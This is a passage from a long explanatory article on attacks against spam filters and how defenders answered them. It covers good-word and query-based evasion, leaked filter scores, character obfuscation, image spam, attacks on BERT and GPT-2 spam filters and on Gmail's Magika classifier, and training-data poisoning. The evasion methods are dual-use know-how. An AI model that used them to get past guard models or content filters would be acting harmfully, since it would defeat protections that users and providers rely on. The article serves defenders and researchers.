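Maximum entropy was the more accurate filter, with 31% fewer misses than naive Bayes on ordinary mail. Without feedback, an attacker needed 149 words to fool it, compared with 112 for naive Bayes. But a thorough search cut those numbers to 9 and 29. The maximum entropy filter relied more heavily on its most informative words, so finding them helped an attacker more. Lowd and Meek trained another version with smaller weights. Attacks on it took 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to exploit than naive Bayes, and shrinking the weights further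 would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist an attacker who knows its weights.

Sending the queries would have cost too little to deter anyone from attacking a filter that protects millions of people. The programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, cites a spammer who charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses. At that rate, the thorough search would cost about $6 and the quick one less than 40 cents. These figures leave out the work of checking which messages arrived. The attacker also needs an account that the filter protects and has to keep the provider from noticing thousands of odd messages.

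An attacker has less reason to study a filter that protects few accounts. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Secrecy helps a defender more when their filter is unlike everyone else's, because the attacker can't reuse what they learn against many victims.

### Evading a filter without reconstructing it

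The word lists in these experiments work on many messages. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) also asked how few changes would get one particular message past the filter if the spammer could only query it. They proved that if the filter only adds up a weight for each word present, the spammer can always find a version that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries needed is polynomial, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

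The spammer starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and lists the words they would have to add to or remove from the spam message to produce it. They undo any change that isn't needed to get past the filter, then look for two changes that they can replace with one. They repeat both steps until neither works.

To see why this ends within twice the minimum, suppose the spammer has to lower the score by $R$ and the best solution does it with $m$ changes. At least one of those changes must lower the score by $R/m$ or more. Now suppose the spammer gets stuck with more than $2m$ changes. None of them is unnecessary, so if the spammer leaves any one out, the rest lower the score by less than $R$. At least $2m$ changes remain, which is enough for $m$ pairs, so some pair must lower the score by less than $R/m$. The spammer could replace that pair with the strong change from the best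 solution and still get through, so they weren't stuck after all. (The full proof also covers changes that the two solutions have in common.)

A spammer can evade a filter without working out its weights, because finding a few changes that get a message through takes much less information than copying the whole filter. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

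A polynomial number of queries can still be large. On the Hotmail filters, the median attack with a 23,000-word dictionary took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With 1,000-word lists, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000. The worst case took almost 6.5 million. The method never found a starting point in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy. When it did find one, the result was usually much better than the proof guarantees. It was within 17% of the minimum over half the time and never more than 50% above it. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that a spammer who knew the field could use far fewer queries.

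*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to a broader class of filters, in which either the accepted or the blocked messages form a region with no dents or holes. A large neural network such as a guard model may not have this property, so these proofs don't guarantee that an attacker can evade one by sending queries, though an attacker might still succeed.

A defender might try to disrupt the search by having the filter give some wrong answers on purpose. Lowd and Meek didn't think this would work in general, because an attacker can repeat each test and take the majority answer. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, the majority of three answers is wrong only about 3% of the time, and the majority of five less than 1%. The attacker then needs three or five times as many tests, but the filter also misclassifies about a tenth of everyone's mail.

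They also considered adding noise only to messages near the threshold, where it would do less harm to other users. But an attacker who got inconsistent answers could then infer that a message was close to getting through. They left open when their formal guarantees would still hold with noise.

### A closed filter that leaked its scores

Some filters reveal more than whether they blocked an email. In 2019 researchers presented an attack on the email filter of Proofpoint, a security company that didn't publish its model. The filter wrote scores into the headers of the emails it processed. According to *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, anyone who collected those scores could build a "copy-cat" model and learn from it how to write emails that would score well. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers used what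 they learned to get past the live system.

Scores are much more useful than verdicts to someone copying a filter. With only verdicts, an attacker learns nothing from a one-word change unless the message is already close to the threshold. A score shows the effect of every change, however far the message is from the threshold. Once the copy is good enough, the attacker can test messages offline, much as if the developer had released the filter.

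Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity as low. The company said the researchers had modelled an interim score, which the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most of its customers also had a newer engine, which updated in real time and scored mail differently for each recipient. Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, and a copied model can be useful even if the score it imitates is only part of the decision. But its defences are sensible. It told customers how to stop rejected mail from carrying scores back to the sender and said they could remove the score header without making the product less effective.

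The case shows that a closed filter can lose much of its secrecy without anyone stealing it. It doesn't show how long the copy stayed useful, and Proofpoint's answer depends mostly on that.

### Words that only one person's filter trusts

Scoring mail differently for each recipient was an old idea by then. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), the essay that did most to popularise naive Bayes filters, argued that each user should have their own word probabilities. Graham received a lot of email about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word was "effectively a kind of password" for sending him mail.

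Graham accepted that new users might start with a shared filter, which spammers could study. But each person's filter would then train on that person's mail, so a spammer who got past the shared version could not count on getting past the others. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, he also argued that the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail, such as the names of friends and terms from one's work, are different for every recipient. He thought spammers had no way of finding them out.

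One advert got through Graham's own filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", along with "morris", the name of a friend. The filter judged a message only by the fifteen words with the most extreme probabilities, so padding a message with ordinary words had no effect, but these words were extreme enough to count. Graham pointed out that the same advert would probably have failed to reach someone who didn't work on programming languages or have a friend called Morris.

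John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, describes testing the idea on his own mail in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the versions got through. He then added a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender see when someone opens the message, and used the results to train a second filter on which words had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through.

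Spammers could find out what a filter had learned, but it was far too expensive to be practical. At the bulk rate Graham cites, sending one person 10,000 messages cost 88 cents, 10,000 times the price of sending one. The attack also fails if the email program doesn't load remote images. Atwood noted with relief in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that an update to Windows XP made Microsoft's Outlook Express block images from unknown senders by default.

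Attackers also had easier methods. In *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a programming mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported collecting the uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web. Around 40% of them were "pure ham" to his filter. He found this less effective than the 10,000 messages but practical, and software that harvests addresses could collect the words along with them. In the same discussion, Peters (2004) described an even simpler trick that he had seen, though very rarely. The spammer replies to something the victim has posted on a public mailing list and quotes the whole post, which is almost certain to contain words the victim's filter associates with legitimate mail.

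Peters doubted that this would make money. It still costs far more than sending one message to millions of people, and someone who opens what looks like a reply and finds an advert is more likely to be angry than to buy anything. Graham was therefore wrong that spammers couldn't learn a person's private words, but right that most wouldn't find it worthwhile. The second point depends on the economics of bulk mail, and an attacker who badly wants to reach one person could easily afford the research.

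Private training also can't protect a filter from a flaw in its public code. Most filters limit how much one word can affect a verdict, but POPFile counted every repetition. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, added the word "one" 1,000 times to a spam message that POPFile had correctly blocked. For this user, "one" was slightly more typical of ham than of spam, with probabilities of 0.536 and 0.464. Each repetition therefore lowered the score by about 0.14, and together they lowered it by about 143, far more than the rest of the message could offset.

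They examined the word counts of several long-time POPFile users and found that between 50% and 80% of the 100 most common English words (leaving out those POPFile ignored) leaned towards ham. From these counts, rather than from measured delivery rates, they estimated that a spammer who picked one of these words would succeed 50% to 80% of the time without querying the filter or knowing anything about the victim. The flaw was easy to fix, for example by capping the number of times a word could count, but while it existed, an attacker needed only the public part of the filter.

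Variety between filters also helps defenders, because a word list that beats one filter can fail completely against another. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added common English words to a very short spam message and tried 1,000 versions at each length. With 100 added words, 943 versions passed SpamBayes as legitimate mail, but none passed CRM114, another learned filter. SpamBayes also let through most versions with 400 random dictionary words, the opposite of what Lowd and Meek found on Hotmail. The difference may come from the training data or from how the filters score messages. Critics also objected that the test emails had almost no header information, which real filters use heavily. Wittel and Wu concluded that spammers would find it easier to attack an organisation in which everyone shares the same filter.

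A shared filter is easier to run than a separate one for each user, and most people won't train their own. Graham himself urged AOL and Microsoft to start their users with filters based on everyone's mail. The Hotmail filters in Lowd and Meek's experiments were shared, so one list of good words would work against every user. Their figures measure the effort of learning a shared filter once, while Graham's argument is about having to repeat that effort for each recipient.

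### Good words against language models

Filters built on language models take word order into account, so adding unrelated good words to spam might have less effect on them. Tang and Li (2025) tested this in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, using filters built from BERT and GPT-2, two early and fairly small language models. They found the good words by analysing a much simpler classifier trained on the same collection of mail, then added them to spam and tested the language models on the altered messages.

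Without added words, the filters missed between 0% and 11% of the spam. When Tang and Li added words after the first sentence, the filters missed between 27% and 47%, and when they worked the words into sentences, the filters missed between 38% and 53%. All of the spam got through when the words came at the very beginning, but words at the end had little effect.

Tang and Li attribute these differences to the way language models use earlier text to interpret what follows. But their filters read only the first 32 tokens of each message, which could also explain the differences. Words added at the beginning could push the spam out of view, and the filter would never have read words added at the end of a longer message. The same limit affects the positions in between. The experiment shows that these particular filters were easy to fool, but not that the models had learned to trust the added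 words.

The words support Graham. They included "kaminski" and "enrononline" for the Enron collection, which came from a business, and "phonetic" and "grammar" for a collection drawn mostly from a linguistics mailing list. None of these would help much against a stranger's filter, and the attackers could find them only because they had mail from the same source as the filter's training data.

Spammers can lower a message's score by adding good words or by using fewer bad ones. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) thought only the second strategy was likely to succeed. He wasn't very worried about it, because spammers would have to rewrite each pitch in less spammy language. He wrote that "it would take AI" to do that automatically, and no spam software could.

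Language models can now rephrase messages easily. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025) cites a study by Afane and colleagues in which rephrasing by a language model substantially reduced the accuracy of phishing detection, including by SpamAssassin and two closed filters, Gmail's and Proofpoint's. Rephrasing doesn't require knowing a filter's weights, so keeping them secret offers less protection against it than against adding good words, though someone with a copy of the filter could still check which versions pass.

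### Retraining on the attack

One response to good words is to judge parts of a message separately, so that innocent text in one part can't cancel out a sales pitch in another. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divided each email into segments and classified it as spam if any segment looked like spam. They found this more robust to good words than the usual approach of adding up evidence over the whole message.

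Lowd and Meek tried the simpler approach of retraining the same filters on messages that contained the attack. They divided their 10,000 test messages in half. They added random words from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam message in the first half until the message got through. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the message as it was. They then added this half to the original training data, duplicating the new messages to give them more influence, and tested the retrained filters on the other half.

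| Filter and search used to find the words | Spam blocked under attack | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, quick search | Down 62.5% | Up 0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, thorough search | Down 87.2% | Up 1.4% |
| Maximum entropy, quick search | Down 99.8% | Up 0.3% |
| Maximum entropy, thorough search | Down 99.9% | Down 0.15% |

All the changes are relative to the spam that the original filter blocked before any attack. The attack almost completely disabled the maximum entropy filter, and retraining restored it. The retrained filters were also slightly more accurate than the originals on unmodified mail.

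The more spammers use a good word, the sooner it stops helping them get past the filter. Once thousands of spam messages contain a word like "meeting", the word is no longer typical of ham, and its weight rises towards zero or becomes positive.

The results probably make the defence look a little better than it would be in practice. Lowd and Meek chose how many times to duplicate the new messages based on what worked best on the test data. The defender also had thousands of correctly labelled examples of the attack, but in practice someone has to notice the attack and label the examples first.

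A more serious limit is that the attacker never adapted. The messages in the second half used words from the same lists that the filter had just trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to find a new list against the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek called the study preliminary and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. If the retrained weights are private, the spammer has to start querying again, which takes perhaps several thousand messages for a quick search, whereas published weights let the spammer read off a new list without sending anything.

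## How did spammers hide words from filters, and why did misspellings and image spam fade?

In a good word attack, spammers let the filter read the sales pitch but add innocent words to outweigh it. They have also tried to hide the pitch from the filter while showing it to the reader. They misspelled words, split them with invisible code and eventually put whole messages in pictures. All these tricks depend on a difference between what a person sees on the screen and what a program finds in the file.

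### The Spammers' Compendium

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote POPFile, began collecting these tricks in January 2003 and published them on his website, The Spammers' Compendium. By 2006 he had 55 of them, all from real spam. In *SPUTR*, Graham-Cumming (2006) proposed sorting them by purpose. Seventeen made suspicious words hard to recognise, and another 11 stopped a filter from dividing the text into words. Most of the others added good words, disguised web addresses or made every copy of a message different.

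| Trick | What the spammer does | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in Space | Puts spaces between the letters of a word | The word, oddly spaced |
| Ze Foreign Accent | Replaces plain letters with accented ones | The word with strange accents |
| Hypertextus Interruptus | Splits a word with comments in the email's formatting code (HTML) | The normal word |
| Blankety Blank | Splits a word with a missing image of zero width | The normal word |
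| Slice and Dice | Builds the text from narrow table columns, so the file contains vertical strips of letters | Normal text |
| Invisible Ink | Adds good words in white on a white background | Nothing |

Misspellings and symbols were the easiest to produce because they needed no HTML. They also gave spammers far more variants than anyone could list in advance. If a reader will accept ten versions of each letter, a six-letter word has a million spellings.

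Look-alike characters are harder for a reader to notice. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts, but computers store them as different characters. A filter that compares stored characters treats a word containing the Cyrillic letter as a new word.

### How a disguise becomes evidence

In the invented message "Order cheap pills by Tuesday", the word "pills" contributed 3.91 of the 5.07 points. If the spammer writes "p1lls" instead, and the filter ignores words it has never seen, the total falls to 1.16. That is below the threshold of 3, so the message gets through.

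The spammer then uses "p1lls" until it appears in 0.5% of spam. Suppose it appears in only 0.001% of legitimate mail, since hardly anyone writes it there. After retraining, the word's weight is the logarithm of 500, or 6.21, and the message scores 7.37. The disguised word now counts for more than "pills" did, because people also write "pills" in legitimate mail.

When spammers invent new spellings, a filter can look for features that many of them share, such as digits in the middle of words, instead of learning each spelling separately. SpamAssassin, for example, had a test called INTERRUPTUS, named after Graham-Cumming's label for words split by HTML comments. Legitimate senders have little reason to split a word this way.

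Cormack (2006) writes in *Email Spam Filtering* that spammers use misspelled words and text in noisy images to fool filters, but that people, or filters that use different techniques, can often recognise both as unique to spam.

In his 2004 talk *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming analysed 28 million spam messages collected between July 2003 and April 2004 by the security company Sophos, where he then worked. About 80% used some kind of trickery, but the share with none was rising, which he attributed to some spammers realising that trickery "makes their spams easier to spot". He had predicted in 2003 that spam would become simpler, but he now thought this was happening more slowly than he'd expected.

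Ten months of data can show that plain spam was becoming more common, but not why spammers chose it. Invisible Ink also remained popular, and the decline of HTML comments, like that of HTML obfuscation generally, has several possible explanations. Still, Graham-Cumming's explanation fits how learned filters work. A disguise helps only until the filter has been trained on enough examples, after which it makes the message easier to catch than plain text would have been.

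### Reading what the reader reads

Filters can also undo the disguise before scoring the message, by stripping accents, joining spaced-out letters and replacing look-alikes with the letters they imitate. This is called normalisation, and it can corrupt text that was never disguised. A "1" could stand for "i" or "l" in a disguised word, but in a product code it is just a 1. A filter that converts Cyrillic letters to Latin ones will garble real Russian. It is safer to score both the original and the normalised text, and to record that the text needed changing, since that may itself be evidence of spam.

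HTML tricks need a different correction. Slides by Graham-Cumming (2003) show a spam message with a long passage of news text inside what a browser would parse as an invalid formatting tag. The browser hid the passage, but a filter that didn't account for this would count its words as signs of legitimate mail. POPFile solved this by ignoring whatever the browser would ignore.

That is difficult because the filter also has to reproduce the browser's errors. In his 2004 talk, Graham-Cumming described spammers exploiting the way Internet Explorer interpreted malformed colour codes. A filter that interpreted the codes differently couldn't determine whether the text would be visible.

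A defender can render the message as an image and read it with text recognition, instead of predicting how a browser will display it. Words that are in the file but missing from the image are probably hidden. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) describes work from 2008 in which Bergholz and colleagues combined text recognition with machine learning to find hidden text, including text hidden by tricks nobody had catalogued. This method takes much more computing than reading the file.

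Other filters score short sequences of characters instead of dividing the text into words. Most of these sequences survive a small change. The word "medication" contains eight three-letter sequences, from "med" to "ion". Writing it as "med1cation" changes three of them and leaves five intact for the filter to score.

Compression models, which Cormack's review also covers, take this further. A compression program stores text in less space by predicting each character from the ones before it. A character that the program gave a probability of $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ bits to store, so predictable text takes up little room. The defender trains one such model on spam and another on ham, then checks which of them compresses a new message better. For a message with characters $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ and models that look back $k$ characters, the difference is

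$$S=\sum_i \log_2\frac{P(c_i\mid c_{i-k}\ldots c_{i-1},\ \text{spam})}{P(c_i\mid c_{i-k}\ldots c_{i-1},\ \text{ham})}$$

$S$ is the number of bits the spam model saves compared with the ham model. The filter blocks the message if $S$ is large enough. The formula resembles the one for naive Bayes, with characters in place of words. An unexpected symbol disturbs the prediction of that character and the next $k$, after which the models predict from familiar text again.

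More recent filters also seem to treat garbled text as a sign of spam, even in legitimate messages. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports one test in which inserting characters into emails caused many more false positives but almost no false negatives. Inserted characters did weaken some of the filters in other tests, so this tendency isn't a general defence.

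### RETVec

Misspellings also cause problems for filters built on language models. These filters usually have a fixed vocabulary of words and parts of words, and a small change can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder from Google that avoids this problem. An encoder turns text into numbers before the rest of the model classifies it.

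RETVec has no vocabulary. It takes up to 16 characters from each word and writes each character's standard code number as 24 binary digits, which gives 384 digits for the word. A small neural network with 230,000 parameters then reduces these to 256 numbers.

The network learned from 88.8 million distinct words in 157 languages, plus some random strings. The researchers made 20 versions of each, 16 of them by adding, removing, replacing or swapping characters. They trained the network to give similar numbers to versions of the same word and dissimilar numbers to different words. "P1lls" should therefore get numbers close to those for "pills" even if no spammer has used that spelling before.

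Bursztein and colleagues tested RETVec on a small language model that sorted news articles by topic. They ran three automated attacks that altered individual characters. On average, the attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time when the model used SentencePiece, a common way of dividing text into pieces, and still succeeded 44.8% of the time when it used RETVec.

Google (2023) announced that using RETVec in Gmail had improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced the false positive rate by 19.4% and cut the model's use of specialised AI chips by 83%. In the paper, Bursztein and colleagues say that the new model caught 38% of the spam that the old one missed, at a false positive rate of 0.80%, but the share of all spam caught rose by only about 0.51 percentage points. These figures imply that the old model missed about 1.3% of spam in the test and the new one about 0.8%.

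For a service as large as Gmail, this is still a lot of spam. But the figures come from Google's own test data and describe one model within a larger filter. They are also hard to reconcile with Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade*, which reports that false negatives fell by nearly 18%.

Google publicly released RETVec's code and trained parameters. This helped spammers less than releasing Gmail's filter would have, because RETVec only represents words and doesn't judge whether a message is spam. Spammers with a copy can check which misspellings it places near the original word, but not how Gmail's private classifier uses that information or what else Gmail checks.

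Google built a second public tool on top of it. In *RETSim*, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) describe a model that finds near-identical texts despite attempts to disguise them. They tested it on 5,252 spam emails from 196 campaigns. Users had reported these emails after Gmail's filter let them through, largely because of their disguises. RETSim's groupings scored 0.949, where 1 means perfect agreement with human reviewers. SimHash, an older fingerprinting method, scored 0.871. Google had used RETSim as its main tool for this job since December 2022, before it published either paper.

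This lets a defender connect a disguised message to one already identified as spam. AOL's simpler fingerprints failed to do this once spammers added hash-busters. Google stopped maintaining RETVec's public code in 2025 and archived it that October, according to Google Research's project page, *RETVec*. That is weak evidence about what Gmail uses now.

Gmail has also relied on Magika, Google's open-source classifier for identifying file types, to send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that the public version had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, which made evasion easier. With Google's permission, they made Magika misidentify files in 90% of cases and got malware through Gmail's checks.

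Nasr and colleagues then developed a defence that assumes Google can keep a small part of the system secret. After Google deployed it, a well-resourced attacker who made almost four times as many changes succeeded only 20% of the time. They point out that the public release also helped, because it let researchers study and improve a real system.

Magika is much closer than RETVec to a service that runs a public guard model unchanged. Its release showed attackers the exact decisions they needed to predict, and Google responded by changing its own copy.

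### Pictures instead of words

Spammers can put their message in a picture instead of misspelling words. An ordinary text filter can't read the message because the image stores it as pixels, not text. Graham-Cumming listed this trick as "The Big Picture" and grouped it with others that stop a filter from dividing text into words.

Image spam rose from 10% to 35% of all spam in 2006, according to Wang, Josephson and colleagues in *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*. Total spam had also doubled within a year, so if both figures are right, the number of image spam messages rose about sevenfold.

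Early image spam was fairly easy to recognise. Defenders computed a fingerprint of each known spam picture and blocked exact copies. They also used text recognition to extract words that a normal filter could check. *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (Fumera, Pillai and Roli, 2006) studied how to add this text analysis to existing filters.

Spammers defeated fingerprints by varying every copy of an image, for example with random dots, borders or slight changes in size. They defeated text recognition by bending letters and adding noisy backgrounds, much like the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) makes the same distinction between the two methods.

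Text recognition was also slow. Virus Bulletin's *High-speed image part recognition*, a summary of a conference talk, calls the computing power that text recognition required the most pressing problem with image spam. Many administrators had restricted their users' ability to receive pictures, which blocked legitimate ones too.

Dredze and colleagues (2007) used less computation by ignoring the picture's content. They trained fast classifiers on simple properties of the image file, such as its format and whether it matched the file's stated format. COMDOM Software's *High Speed Image Part Recognition* (2007) objected that such a classifier learns about "envelopes, not their content". COMDOM was presenting its own method, but the criticism is reasonable because a spammer can save the same picture in another format without the reader seeing any difference.

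Wang, Josephson and colleagues made better use of spammers' habit of sending pictures in bulk. A spammer typically designed one template and had software produce millions of variations. If a filter caught a few of these by other means, such as bait addresses or user reports, it could look for similar pictures.

The difficulty was deciding how close a resemblance should count. The researchers represented each picture as a list of numbers describing features such as its colours. They then measured the distance from each known spam picture $s$ to every picture in a collection $H$ of 100,000 legitimate ones, and used the smallest distance as the threshold:

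$$\tau(s)=\min_{h\in H} d(s,h)$$

A new picture counted as a match if it was closer to the spam picture $s$ than any legitimate picture was. Wang, Josephson and colleagues based the threshold on legitimate pictures because these change slowly, whereas spammers constantly alter theirs. They ran three filters that measured different features and combined their votes. In a test on 10 million legitimate pictures, the false positive rate was below 0.001%, or fewer than 100 pictures. An earlier method that classified each picture on its own had caught 81% of image spam with a false positive rate of about 1%, which would be about 100,000 pictures in the same test.

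Virus Bulletin's *The medium or the message?* (2006) describes a similar approach that compared the proportions of colours in each picture. These methods can't catch the first pictures in a new campaign, but they make the millions that follow less useful to the spammer.

Obscuring the text in an image could also reveal it as spam. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007), in *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection*, proposed looking for signs that someone had tried to defeat text recognition, without reading the text. Legitimate senders usually want their text to be clear, so a deliberately noisy background is suspicious, just as the spelling "p1lls" is. Their evaluation was preliminary and used a small personal collection of spam, so it gives the idea some support but doesn't show that the method would work at a large provider.

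### Why did image spam fade?

Estimates of how much image spam rose and fell depend on whose mail is counted. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, analysed 5.5 million messages that Guenter's bait addresses received between 1998 and 2013. Image attachments never appeared in more than 5% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 35% of all spam in 2006. Guenter's addresses may have missed the largest image campaigns, or the two counts may have defined image messages differently. His archive therefore can't show when image spam fell, though it suggests that pictures were uncommon by 2013, when about 80% of the messages were in a simple text format.

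Better filters are the most obvious explanation for the fall. Researchers published several detectors in 2006 and 2007, and some identified spam by the features that spammers had added to escape earlier detectors. But large email providers may not have used these detectors, and none of the papers measured how spammers responded.

Pictures also took more bandwidth to send. COMDOM noted that text recognition had pushed spammers towards larger and more complex images. If a picture makes a message ten times as large, a hijacked computer with a slow connection can send only about a tenth as many. This limit can't have been decisive on its own, since spammers kept sending pictures throughout 2006 despite it. It would have mattered more once filters began blocking most of the pictures.

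Action against stock fraud could explain a quicker drop. Fraudsters bought cheap shares, sent spam to push the price up and then sold. Images suited this fraud because the reader needed only the company's name. Someone selling pills has to get the customer to a website, and filters can check a link in the email against a blocklist. In March 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended trading in 35 companies whose shares spammers had been promoting. If stock fraud was paying for much of the image spam, the suspensions made sending it less attractive, even without better filters.

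Spammers also moved to PDF attachments in 2007, which suggests that pictures had become less effective. A PDF escapes a filter that reads only the body of an email, but programs can often extract its text. According to Virus Bulletin's summary, filters for some of these other formats were relatively easy to build. The recipient also has to open the attachment, and most people won't open one from a stranger to get a stock tip.

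Wang, Irani and Pu suggest another reason pictures were rare: services such as Gmail hide images until the user chooses to see them. Hiding images would affect pictures stored on a website more than attached ones. It would also explain a steadily low level of image spam better than a rise and fall.

Filters and securities enforcement together seem the most likely explanation for the decline of image spam. Enforcement can explain why using it to promote stocks, a profitable use, became riskier in early 2007, while filters can explain why other spammers didn't take over the technique. The evidence is too limited to say which mattered more.

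### QR codes

Phishers have since started using pictures to hide links. QR-code phishing, still common in 2025 and 2026, puts the link in a square pattern that the victim scans with a phone. A filter that looks for links only in the text won't find it. Scanning the code may also move the victim from a work computer with security software to a personal phone without any.

Distorted text got past filters because people could read it but programs couldn't. A QR code has to be readable by the victim's phone, so a filter can decode it too and check the link like any other. The phisher can't distort the code much without making it unreadable to the phone as well.

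The filter still has to find the code, which may be inside an attachment, and the link may lead to a new site that isn't on any blocklist. These are problems of cost and speed, though, and don't require the defender to solve the kind of recognition problem that image spam posed in 2006.

### When the wording is new but normal

A message rephrased by a language model, as in the phishing study by Afane and colleagues, has no visible disguise, so a filter loses the evidence that made obfuscation backfire. "P1lls" was useful to a filter because hardly any legitimate sender wrote it, but plenty of legitimate senders now use AI to write email. Suppose half of spam and 40% of ham were AI-written (invented figures), and a detector could identify AI-written text perfectly. Being AI-written would then add only 0.22 to a message's spam score, compared with 6.21 for "p1lls". Real detectors make mistakes,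 which would weaken this evidence further. Those mistakes also make it hard to measure how much spam is AI-written.

Rewriting also makes it harder to match one message to another. Zhang and colleagues designed RETSim to find texts with similar characters and words, rather than similar meanings. If a language model rewrites an advert from scratch for every recipient, two copies may share very little wording. A defender can compare meanings instead, but legitimate adverts and bank notices often mean nearly the same thing as fraudulent ones.

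The spammer still needs the recipient to do something. Cormack calls the part of a message that serves this purpose its payload, which may be a product name, a link or a telephone number. New wording doesn't hide the payload, so a filter can check where a link leads or whether a phone number has appeared in other spam. It can also consider who sent the message. Years before spammers had language models, Virus Bulletin (2014) observed that filters were already looking at far more than content, with some success.

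### The reader's patience

Spammers never stopped disguising words. Virus Bulletin's 2014 article describes a phishing email that used a text-direction character to hide its wording. The campaigns in RETSim's test, which had reached Gmail inboxes, used look-alike and invisible characters. *BitAbuse* (2025) collects visually altered phishing texts for people who build defences. But spammers could alter text only so much, because a person had to read it and then trust it.

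Cormack estimates that spam can be profitable if one recipient in 10,000 responds, or perhaps even fewer. At that rate, 10 million delivered messages bring 1,000 responses. Suppose a disguise doubles the number of messages delivered but makes them look so odd that the response rate falls to a third. The spammer now gets about 670 responses from 20 million messages, and so earns less than before even though more spam gets past the filter.

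Readers tolerate more strangeness in some pitches than in others. Someone who wants cheap pills may not mind a misspelled name, but a bank's customer has good reason to distrust a notice about their "acc0unt". Image spammers faced the same limit. Wang, Josephson and colleagues thought that the pictures in a campaign stayed similar enough to match partly because spammers didn't want to obscure the message too much.

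Nasr and colleagues explain that an altered image or sentence has to keep its meaning for a human, and that extreme changes may alert the person even if they fool the classifier. Malware has no such limit, because a malicious file only has to run, so its author can change thousands of bytes that nobody will look at. Text written for a language model may escape the limit too, since a disguised message that would put a person off may still convey its meaning to the model.

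## Did poisoning the training data work?

Researchers have poisoned spam filters in experiments, and spammers have tried to poison Gmail's filter, but there is little public evidence that spammers gained much from it. Poisoning is possible because filters retrain on recent mail, which gives spammers some influence over what the filters learn. Retraining also helps a filter, because it soon stops trusting a word typical of legitimate mail if spammers overuse it.

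Spammers can poison a filter's training data to get spam delivered, by training the filter to classify it as legitimate. They can also use poisoning to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off and then receive all the spam.

In the earlier invented example, the good word "meeting" had a weight of −1.39. If spammers use it until it appears in 8% of spam, twice its share of ham, retraining changes its weight to +0.69. The word then no longer helps spammers, but it counts against every legitimate message that contains it.

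### Common words and junk messages

Stern, Mason and Shepherd measured this effect in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Graham-Cumming reviewed their results two years later. The filter's precision, the share of messages classified as spam that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. But the filter was poor to begin with. In the first test, about one in six of the messages it blocked was legitimate even before the words were added, and few people would keep a filter like that.

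Stern and his co-authors proposed ignoring common words or moving their scores towards neutral, because an attacker can easily guess those words. The filter would then depend more on words peculiar to one person's mail, which Graham also thought were the hardest for spammers to discover.

Graham-Cumming tested a way of getting spam delivered without using good words. A naive Bayes filter can estimate how typical a word is of spam by dividing the number of spam messages that contain it by the total number of spam messages. A spammer can lower this estimate by sending junk without the word, which increases the total. If 50 of 1,000 spam messages and 0.1% of ham messages contain "pills", the word's weight is 3.91. Another 9,000 junk messages without the word reduce its weight to 1.61. The larger share of spam also raises the first term of the score by 2.30, but that increase counts only once,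 while the weight of every word missing from the junk falls by 2.30.

He tried this on 10,075 of his own messages, using a filter that automatically retrained on every message with its own classifications as the labels. Each junk message had the header of a real spam message and a single random eight-letter word as its body. He needed 341,700 of these junk messages to get 101 of his 3,417 spam messages through, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

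That is about 3,400 junk messages for each advert delivered to one person. At the same ratio, a spammer attacking a shared filter would have to send a hundred times as much junk as all the spam the provider receives. The defender could also stop the attack by deleting rarely seen words or by not training on everything. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". He also noticed that companies' opinions matched their products. Two that sold other kinds of filter claimed poisoning worked, and one that sold a Bayesian filter claimed it had little effect.

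### Sending the dictionary

Making a filter block ham turned out to need far fewer messages. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, which had over 700,000 downloads and used much the same learning method as SpamAssassin's learned component. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw score:

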